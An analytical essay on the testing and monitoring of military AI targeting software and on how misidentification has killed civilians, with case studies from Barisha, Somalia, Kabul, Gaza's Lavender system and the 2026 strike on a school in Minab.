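Ten conditions with four values each produce about a million combinations. Testers can't run 3,000 trials on each, which would take more than three billion trials. They can cover every pair of values with far fewer, because each trial counts towards many pairs. For example, filming a vehicle at dusk, in snow and from the north tests dusk with snow, snow with north, and dusk with north.

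Each pair of values, such as dusk and snow, appears in one-sixteenth of a balanced set of trials. A set of 48,000 trials would therefore include 3,000 for every pair, and 192,000 would include 3,000 for every combination of three values. The set of 48,000 would also include about 47 trials for any given combination of five values, enough to detect that the software fails in more than half of such cases but not that it fails in one in a hundred.

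Some evidence suggests that testing combinations of only a few conditions catches most faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied failures in ordinary software, including medical device software and a web browser. Most failures needed only one or two conditions to trigger them, and none needed more than six. Neural networks may behave differently, because they have no separate lines of code for separate cases. The experiments by Uselis and colleagues on unseen combinations at least support testing more combinations rather than more images of the same ones.

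The method finds only failures that involve conditions the testers have listed. For example, they can test snow combined with dusk only if they have thought to include snow. In 2022, the list evidently did not include missing turrets.

### Monitoring in use

Because no list is complete, armies also have to check the software while they use it. Large drops in performance show up quickly. Suppose analysts check whether the software finds 20 vehicles they know are in the area. Software that normally recognises 60% will find eight or fewer only about 6% of the time, while software that has dropped to 30% will do so about 89% of the time. Such a check takes a morning and could have revealed the problem in the Philippines.

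Rare errors are much harder to monitor. Suppose the rate at which a system wrongly flags civilian vehicles rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Among 3,000 civilian vehicles, analysts would expect nine errors instead of three, and chance could sometimes hide the difference. Yet that increase would matter more to civilians on the road than a drop in the share of tanks found.

Maven's record in Ukraine is the best public evidence that monitoring can work. People noticed that the models were failing, got new images and had the models retrained. In 2021 and 2022 the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there. It could do this partly because analysts were looking at the detections before anyone fired. Cropsey, an Air Force official, recommends narrow uses for a similar reason. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that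 operators can check software when they still have "a fairly good intuition" of what its results should look like.

Analysts have less evidence about the errors of an autonomous weapon. If it fails to recognize a target, there is no record of the miss unless someone else finds the target. When a drone destroys itself in the attack, its last images may be lost if the radio link is jammed. Aerial views of a burnt-out truck may not show whether it was carrying pipes or rockets, so to count mistaken strikes, somebody has to go to the site and ask who was in the truck.

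## How misidentification has killed civilians

Larry Lewis of CNA, an American non-profit that runs the Center for Naval Analyses, has spent years studying why military operations harm civilians by mistake. He and his colleagues have analysed more than 2,000 incidents from about twenty years of war, including in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They reconstruct incidents from operational records, press reports and evidence from civil society groups.

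### Pathways to harm

CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies twelve pathways to civilian harm, and every incident followed at least one of them. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, trace the harm to two main causes: misidentification, in which forces mistake civilians for a military target and attack them, and collateral damage, in which forces attack a real target and also harm civilians.

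| Cause | What goes wrong | Example with the pickup on the dirt road |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification: misperception | Civilians' appearance or behaviour makes them seem a threat | The pipe looks like a machine gun |
| Misidentification: misassociation | Correct information about a target becomes attached to civilians | After the trees, the drone follows the wrong white pickup |
| Collateral damage: unnoticed presence | Nobody sees the civilians before the attack | A child is asleep in the cab of a real gun truck |
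| Collateral damage: transient presence | Civilians arrive around the time of the attack | A motorcyclist overtakes the gun truck |
| Collateral damage: unexpected effects | The weapon misses, damages more than planned or sets off other explosives | Ammunition in the gun truck explodes beside a house |
| Collateral damage: expected harm | The attacker foresees the deaths and judges them proportionate | The commander accepts that people at a market stall will die |

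Between 2006 and 2008, American and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm on the assumption that civilians were dying because they were near real targets, but the number of incidents kept rising. Lewis's team later found that in about half the cases the target itself was civilian, so more accurate bombs would not have helped in those cases.

Many misperceptions came from misreading people's behaviour. In the first half of 2005, American forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys, often by firing at drivers who had not stopped. Drivers could easily miss a soldier waving in the dust. Some soldiers used green warning lasers, which drivers took as a signal to go. Signs, rumble strips and a second warning flare made drivers' behaviour easier to interpret. In one incident, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and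 suspected that they were laying a bomb. Before firing, the crew moved to another viewpoint and saw that the two were children.

CNA's records probably undercount misidentification, because a unit that believes it has killed fighters has little reason to open an inquiry. Mistakes are more obvious when the unit sees civilians enter the blast area, as when a bus drives into it.

### Where software could help

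Lewis and Ilachinski propose using AI to warn of people moving into the target area, point out changes since planners estimated civilian harm, detect when a drone has started following a different vehicle, and recognise protective symbols such as the red cross. Crews often miss these symbols because infrared sensors do not show colour well.

CNA says AI could at least partly mitigate all twelve pathways, but it reached this conclusion by matching causes of harm with existing techniques, not by testing the combined system. Some direct evidence comes from the Australian armed forces' field experiments on recognising symbols, which Lewis and Ilachinski say showed that the function was useful. Maven's quick detection of the shepherd in recorded video also supports the idea of warnings about passers-by. Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that people noticed him in time to call off the strike,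 so the detection shows only that the software could have warned them sooner.

None of the four functions can determine why someone is digging in a road. To address that problem, Lewis and Ilachinski want better records of civilian life, such as the locations of clinics and aid offices. Armed forces already study a suspect's "pattern of life", meaning his movements and routines, but they mostly compare it with places linked to the enemy. Software could also check his stops against a list of civilian places, if someone kept the list up to date.

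The same detection that could protect a passer-by can also draw an attack on him.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. Two friends were driving Barakat Ahmad Barakat through the village in their van, on his way home from work at an olive press. The friends were cousins aged 27 and 30, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*.

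Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both cousins, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The account of Maven's role comes from Manson's book.

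In the Pentagon's account, as reported in NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), gunmen had already fired on American troops when the van passed through the same spot and drove towards other troops further down the road. An aircraft fired warning shots about 50 feet in front of the van and attacked when it kept going. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the raid's commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said the van had "displayed hostile intent".

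At an assumed speed of 40 km/h, a van covers 50 feet in about 1.4 seconds, roughly the time a driver needs to react. NPR found that there was hardly any time to respond between the warning shots and the airstrike. Either an attacker or a startled driver might keep driving for a few seconds after an explosion in the dark, so the van's failure to stop was little evidence that it carried attackers. The earlier gunfire was better evidence of danger in the area, but it didn't connect the van to the gunmen.

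The military found no weapons in the van and no sign that the men had fired, according to GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia that carried NPR's reporting. A 14-page military review still concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians, according to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, whose author worked for Airwars, which had submitted evidence to the military. Truthout's *Secret Document Reveals US Covered Up Evidence of Civilian Deaths* adds that the reviewers doubted Barakat's account but never interviewed him, and that the military had not compiled the recommended intelligence file to support its claim that the men were enemy fighters. The Pentagon later reopened the case, but Shabibi writes that it never released the results.

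The men's status therefore remains officially disputed, although the public evidence favours Barakat. If he is right, Maven correctly recognised a vehicle on the road, and the fatal mistake was made by people who judged that its occupants meant to attack.

Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which overstates what the software did. But if the account of Maven's role is correct, the detection may have affected the outcome. Without it, the van might have driven past unnoticed, or it might have alarmed the troops down the road anyway. A system can therefore contribute to a wrongful attack without making an error, by showing people something new when they have only seconds to interpret it.

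### Maven in Somalia

In December 2017, the Maven team also brought its software to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. Airwars compared its records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. The deaths per strike are calculated from those totals.

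| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike.

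The evidence that each strike became more dangerous is weak. The fractions in the last row imply about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 before Maven and 31 out of 153 afterwards. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. A strike on one crowded building can also change the death toll a great deal when the totals are this small.

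Airwars does not inspect most of these sites itself. *Back Again*, a 2023 study that used its data, lists Airwars' sources as news media, military statements, other investigators, official replies to information requests and Somali Twitter. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the second period combines records from two organisations. The same page gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007. This range covers only declared or likely American strikes for which the reporting is fair or American forces have confirmed the deaths. The minimums in the comparison add up to 104 for four years alone, so they probably include less certain cases or later additions.

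Like Airwars, US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, recorded an increase in strikes. It counted 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and already 28 by early 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The command disputed many reports of civilian deaths, saying that al-Shabaab, the Islamist group it was fighting, used old or doctored footage and forced some residents to make false claims.

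Besides Maven, the rules for strikes in Somalia also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led Africa Command, told journalists the next month that he would keep that standard, according to Informed Comment (2018). But the designation loosened other rules. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, the command could now attack anyone it considered a member of al-Shabaab. Previously, the person also had to threaten the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack.

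These changes could explain more strikes and deaths even without the software. Amnesty International dated the surge in strikes to April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. Those eight months fall within Airwars' "before" period, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones either. A better test would compare April to November 2017, when the new rules applied without Maven, with the months just after the software arrived, but the published totals aren't divided that way.

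It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven at first. According to Lawfare's review of Manson's book, special operators found the early software useless and disconnected it. Use grew later, and Maven was partly meant to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the rise in strikes. This is impossible to check because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians". The public record from Somalia, including Airwars' figures, shows no such benefit, but it also doesn't show that the software misidentified anyone who died.

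### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American forces expected another attack, and intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later, drones followed a white Corolla for about eight hours.

The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, a 43-year-old aid worker. Analysts watched him stop at a building they linked to the group and later saw men load containers into the car. The containers held water, but the analysts concluded that they held explosives. When Ahmadi pulled into the courtyard of his home, the commander of the strike cell ordered a missile attack. It killed Ahmadi and nine relatives, including seven children, according to Common Dreams.

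The Pentagon admitted the mistake less than three weeks later, after journalists had investigated. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, blamed execution errors, communication failures and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting it. Said also found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed (Marguiles, 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*).

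The probability formula used for the men at the well shows how confirmation bias can build up over eight hours. Suppose there was initially a 1% chance that this Corolla belonged to the bomber. Analysts then made five observations, such as a stop, a bag changing hands and containers going into the boot. Each was as likely for an aid worker as for a bomber, so the probability should have stayed at 1%. If the analysts expected a bomber and treated each observation as three times as likely for a bomber, the odds would rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and the probability to about 71%. These figures are invented, but they show why longer surveillance doesn't necessarily make people more accurate, since it also gives them more ambiguous events to misread.

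Evidence suggesting that Ahmadi was a civilian was also available. One of the car's stops was the office of his employer, an aid organisation registered with the US Agency for International Development. If such a stop were 20 times as likely for an aid worker, it would lower the 71% to about 11%. Lewis and Ilachinski note that the American military checked suspects' stops against suspected enemy locations but had no matching process for civilian ones. The analysts could therefore count a stop against Ahmadi more easily than in his favour.

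The failure to see the children was a separate error. Said found that the video showed a child about two minutes before the missile hit, but he added that a viewer could easily miss it. Lewis and Ilachinski think software that warned of people entering the area might have given the crew time to look again. If someone had acted on the warning, it might have saved the family even if everyone still believed Ahmadi was a bomber.

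Investigators disagree more about responsibility for this strike than about the facts. Said found no violation of the law and called it an honest mistake, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The military first cited a large secondary explosion as evidence that the car held explosives, but later thought a gas tank was the more likely cause. It made a similar claim about secondary explosions from the van at Barisha, but Common Dreams says that claim was untrue. Believing that a target is hostile can thus affect how people interpret the blast as well as the video before it.

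Defenders of machine targeting can fairly cite the Kabul strike, because the people who misidentified the target were desperate to prevent another bombing, and no computer has been shown to feel desperation. But a classifier could have made the same mistake without any emotion if its designers had given it the same list of suspicious places and no list of aid offices.

### Lavender in Gaza

The errors in Barisha and Kabul surprised the people who made them. In Gaza, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army measured the errors of Lavender, a system that scored people as suspected militants, and then decided they were acceptable. His account, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

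Lavender marked people using surveillance data, not images. Abraham's sources said that the army approved its widespread use after officers checked several hundred of the people it marked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The people wrongly marked included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and residents who shared a name and nickname with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

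If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the roughly 37,000 people it marked as suspects, it marked about 3,700 people by mistake. This figure is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. If the officers checked 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7% and 14%, which would mean about 2,600 to 5,200 people were wrongly marked.

About 2.3 million people lived in Gaza, so 3,700 mistakes amount to about one resident in 600. Measured that way, the system would look excellent, which is the same base-rate effect as in the Pakistani phone search. The 10% also depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation, and a person can be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter.

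Officers still had to approve the names. One told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but even an alert officer couldn't use it to catch a male civil defence worker, because it didn't cover the evidence of membership. Automation bias may also have made officers too ready to accept the names.

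Abraham also reported that in the early weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes on junior militants to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians each, and often attacked the men at home. This limit may have contributed more to civilian deaths than Lavender's error rate. As a hypothetical example, if the army attacked 1,000 people on the list, 100 of them wrongly marked as militants, and each strike killed five other civilians, 5,100 civilians would die. A perfect list would prevent 600 of those deaths, the 100 misidentified people and the 500 killed with them, but the other 4,500 civilians would still die in strikes on real militants.

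The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. It also rejected the claim that it ignored proportionality. The two accounts may describe the same software but disagree about how officers used it, because officers could treat a database's output as a list of targets. The military has not published records showing how long officers spent on each name or what they checked.

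An army can't eliminate error, and the law doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. But a 10% error rate is a reason to doubt every name on the list, and so to treat each person as a civilian until someone has examined the evidence. If Abraham's account is correct, the army knew the rate and chose not to examine the evidence.

### Recognition, assessment and accepted error

The public evidence about these cases supports different conclusions about the cause of the deaths.

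| Case | Wrong recognition | Wrong situation assessment | Decision to accept known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barisha | None reported; Maven found a real vehicle | Yes, if Barakat's account is true: people inferred an intention to attack | Not shown |
| Somalia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; looser rules may have accepted more risk |
| Kabul | In part: people mistook water containers for explosives and missed a child | Yes: people inferred that an aid worker was a bomber | Not shown |
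| Gaza | Not recognition in images | Yes, for people wrongly marked as militants | Yes, if Abraham's sources are right |

Recognition errors may be more common than the table suggests, because people can discard them before an attack, as they could with the flying school buses that Maven reported. An autonomous weapon would remove that check, so errors like the Patriot battery's attack on the British Tornado might happen more often.

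Better recognition alone would have changed little at Barisha, where the software had already found the van. In Kabul, sharper video might have revealed the child and shown that the containers were ordinary, but it would not have shown what was in them. In Gaza, a better classifier would have spared some of the people marked by mistake, but not the families of correctly identified militants. When people choose a building from an outdated record, as they did at Minab, even a perfect image of that building may not reveal the mistake.

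## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The missiles hit the building they were aimed at. American targeting records still listed it as a naval facility, about nine years after new walls had separated the school from the base next door.

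### How the school stayed on the target list

The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. It relies heavily on unnamed officials from the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances between the school and the base, apparently finished by 2017. *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (ARY News, 2026), relaying New York Times reporting, dates the barrier and the separate entrance to 2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

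In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the database that the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected its record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that people still update largely by hand. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The military had the same problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

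As the war approached, planners at US Central Command looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. The Minab site was entered into Maven Smart System with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day.

In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare such a list, partly because they had to assess how each target served the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes. The ranking may have been sound, because a Revolutionary Guard naval facility suited the aims of the operation. But comparing a target with those aims does not test whether the site is still a naval facility.

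Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who will be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Pentagon expanded them after the Kabul strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The officials also blame a decision to leave the team out of planning. Its review was customary but not required. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab, but it would have had a fair chance of doing so because finding nearby schools is part of the team's job.

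Central Command could also have asked for target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It is not public whether anyone requested it for Minab.

The last step was the launch of two Tomahawks, cruise missiles that fly to coordinates their operators supply. ARY News reported that Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes a UN fact-finding mission's conclusion that the school was "the intended point of impact". The first missile hit the lower floor, and shortly afterwards the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

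### How many people died

Counts of the dead differ, mainly between early and later Iranian figures. Iran first said the strike had killed more than 175 children and teachers, according to The Express Tribune's *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* (2026). A UN special rapporteur told the Human Rights Council that at least 175 had died, according to a UN transcript. In November, Iran's mission to the United Nations still put the total at 168, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*.

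But the prosecutor in Minab had by then lowered the count to 156, according to the same paper's *Do not forget Minab*. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, which adds up to 156. The UN mission also found that at least 156 people had died. This is the best-supported figure, although Tehran Times' breakdown has seven parents instead of nine. Early counts were likely to change because relatives were still searching for the dead. One father told the news agency EFE, whose report ABC Color carried, that he spent four days going through morgues and hospitals before he found his son.

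The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. This count could be consistent with 120 dead pupils if three of the other victims were also children, but neither source explains the difference.

### Public evidence and unnamed officials

Outsiders can check what happened to the building much more easily than what happened inside Central Command.

| Part of the account | Public evidence | What rests on unnamed officials |
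|---|---|---|
| The compound became a school | Satellite images and Iranian business listings | Little |
| An analyst noted the changes in 2019 | None | The whole claim |
| The old record went into Maven | None | The whole claim |
| List preparation fell from hours to minutes | General descriptions of what Maven does | Its use for this campaign's lists |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | None | The whole claim |
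| American Tomahawks hit the school | Video, missile fragments and the UN findings | That some Pentagon staff knew within hours |

The claims about Central Command look better corroborated than they are, because several outlets repeat the same reporting. Hindustan Times and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* both summarise Bloomberg's investigation and add no new sources on the inquiry. Anonymous officials may also want to shift blame to staff cuts, software or another agency. Still, their account is detailed and fits the satellite images and the earlier New York Times report about outdated data.

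The Pentagon has not released its own report, which could settle much of this. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers said they intended to hold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 27 November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon still had not published its conclusions.

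A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The 30 days would not start until the investigation ends, and the Pentagon says it is still going on. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, have promised to investigate how Hegseth has run the Pentagon, according to The Straits Times' *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war*.

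The secrecy also has a practical drawback. CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a few officers see the investigation's interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used them. As of early July, nobody had ordered the broader intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this importance. If other records had the same fault, the people relying on them may not have known.

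### Competing explanations

| Who | Explanation | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Former military officials | Human analysts missed the changes or failed to update the records | Why no later check exposed the error |
| Officials from the Pentagon inquiry | Old intelligence, haste, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI | Why staff expected Maven to find old intelligence |
| Palantir | The data were not its responsibility, and no evidence shows a fault in its software | Whether the company knew what users expected |
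| UN fact-finding mission | The United States failed to verify the target and acted recklessly | Which people knew of the risk |
| US government | The matter is under investigation, and the United States does not target civilians | How the school became a target |

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) made an early case against human analysts. It cited former officials who said that the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance and kept on a list for years. Lawyers examine such lists, and reviewers check the targets again in the last day or two before an attack. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. On this account, the reviewers had little reason to request a comparison because their information was outdated.

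The age of the imagery does not by itself explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. Images from about 2019 should have shown the walls, which were finished by 2017, and probably the pitch and play markings visible in 2018. Either nobody examined the images closely, or someone did and mistook the school for part of the base. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

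Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than people can, and even an internet search would have turned up the school. Some staff at Central Command apparently made a similar assumption and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials in the Los Angeles Times. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, but software that reads many sources does not check them against one another unless someone has built that function.

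The analysts and overreliance on AI can therefore both be to blame. The analysts left a false record in the database, and staff who believed that the software would catch such records had less reason to look for them. This resembles automation bias, except that the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, rather than accepting a wrong answer from Maven about whether the building was a school. As far as anyone has shown, Maven never assessed that question.

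Palantir's narrow defence is plausible. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contracts do not cover. In Parnas's terms, the software may have met its specification and still have been unreliable in use. Palantir also employs former senior officers inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. They were well placed to learn what users expected of it, but no public evidence shows that they did.

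The role of large language models is less clear. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and says that language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. No public evidence shows whether any language model read or summarised the Minab record.

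The gravest accusation comes from the United Nations mission, which found that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" because American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and attacked anyway. That would make the attack reckless, since negligence requires only that the attacker should have known about the risk. The mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

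The evidence of a failure to verify is strong, since the school was easy to identify and the mission found no sign of military use. The evidence of recklessness is harder to assess. The 2019 note does not show that commanders knew about the school, because it never reached them. But CNN reported that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran, for the sake of "expediency". If so, they knew some of their records were unreliable, even if they did not know which ones. The Pentagon's unpublished interviews are probably the best evidence of who received those warnings.

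The mission also reported that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The old database record does not explain that intelligence. Both accounts could be true, since a report about a commander would seem more credible if the database already called the building a naval facility. But a report of a commander's current location needs recent confirmation, and looking for him would have given someone a reason to examine the site as it was in February 2026.

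The American government has answered few of these points. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran, although weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the damage to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives. In June, President Trump said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, but on 14 July he told Fox News he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The White House answered the UN report by attacking the Human Rights Council and saying that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. ARY News wrote in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but according to ABC Color, Washington still had not done so in late November.

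The uncorrected record matters most among the causes the officials cite, because an accurate one would have taken the school off the target list before any later step. Maven's speed is less clearly a cause. If staff had spent hours matching targets to objectives, they might have noticed something odd about Minab, but that work was not designed to check whether a site had changed. The pace of the campaign more clearly did harm, because it left people less time for every other check.

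### A failure of situation assessment

Nothing in the public account suggests that recognition software mislabelled the school, so Maven's recognition rates have little relevance here. A perfect classifier could have labelled the site as a two-storey building inside a wall, which would have been correct both before and after the compound became a school. But the building's use had changed, and its use determines whether it may lawfully be attacked.

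In Endsley's terms, this was a failure of comprehension. The analyst perceived the changes in 2019 and wrote them down, but nobody connected the note to the building's entry in the target database. Knowledgeable people with enough time could find the information about Minab. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. The case differs in this respect from that of the armed men at the well, whose status nobody could determine from the image.

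Probability theory shows why connecting the evidence mattered so much. The calculation assumes that one in a thousand of the sites listed as military has become a school, that each clue at Minab was more likely at a converted site than at an ordinary base, and that the clues are independent. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Evidence added in turn | How much likelier if the site is now a school | Chance that it is a school |
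|---|---|---|
| The database record alone | – | 0.1% |
| A new wall and a separate entrance | 20 times | 2% |
| Painted walls and play markings | 50 times | 50% |
| A business listing for a school at that place | 100 times | 99% |

Judged by the wall alone, the site would still very probably have been military, since bases have walls too. Someone who saw only that clue could reasonably have kept the site on the list, but should have looked further before aiming a missile at it. Together, the clues make it nearly certain that the site was a school. Combining them was not limited by combinatorial growth or computing power, because there were only a few clues, all about one known building.

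Under Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, a school is presumed to be civilian if there is doubt about its use. This presumption only helps if someone realises that the building is normally a school. The record listed it as a naval facility, so a commander who read nothing else would have had no reason to doubt its military use.

### Whether automatic cross-checks would have caught it

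After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they work, because the person did not say how many records the software had checked, how many errors it had missed or how many valid targets it had flagged by mistake.

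Whether such a check would have worked at Minab depends on what the software could compare.

| Check | What it could have found at Minab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the record | A classification that nobody had corrected for years | Many valid targets also have old records |
| Notes in other intelligence systems | The analyst's remarks from 2019 | The software needs access to those systems |
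| Public maps and business listings | A school at the target's coordinates | Listings can be missing, misplaced or false |
| Old and new satellite images | New walls, entrances and play markings | Changes do not always mean civilian use |

Software that checked only the intelligence already in Maven for inconsistencies might have found none, because the 2019 note was in a system with no link to the target database. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. Linking the databases would have been the most direct remedy, provided the software could tell that the note and the target record concerned the same building. Even then, a remark that the site had been modified might not have ruled it out as a target, but should have prompted someone to look again.

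Checking the target against public listings would probably have flagged it too. Some targeting experts have suggested doing this automatically with services such as Google Maps. The software would have to compare exact positions, because many bases are near schools and flagging every target within a few hundred metres of one would produce a long list. A school near the target is a reason to use a smaller weapon or strike at another hour, but a school at the aim point means the target itself may be wrong. At Minab the aim point was the school, so even a strict comparison would have flagged it if the listing gave the right location.

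An enemy could exploit such a check by listing its bases as schools. Software should therefore refer a flagged target to a person rather than remove it automatically. It should also not approve a target merely because public maps show no civilian building there, since they omit many.

An automatic check reduces the number of targets that people must examine closely, but someone still has to examine the ones it flags. Suppose that a list has 1,000 targets, of which five are civilian sites with outdated records. The software finds four of the five but also flags 10% of the valid targets, so it produces about 104 flags, four of them correct. If each takes half an hour to examine, the work takes 52 hours. Ten specialists could finish in a little over five hours, but one would need six and a half working days. Ten and one are the sizes of Central Command's civilian-harm team before and after the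 cuts, but the other figures are invented.

People also have to act on the result. If CNN's sources are right that commanders ignored general warnings about old intelligence, they might have ignored an automatic one too. A warning about one building is harder to dismiss, especially if the software keeps the target off the strike list until a named officer has looked at recent evidence and cleared it. Under pressure to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, that officer could still clear it carelessly, but investigators would know who cleared it and what the officer had seen.

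Checking whether Palantir's new functions flag the school on the February target list would prove little, because the designers already knew what had gone wrong at Minab. A better test would have people outside the company choose other sites that have changed from military to civilian use, and mix those sites' old records with records of valid targets. The testers could then count the outdated records the software missed and the valid targets it wrongly flagged.

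## Whether human review catches the errors

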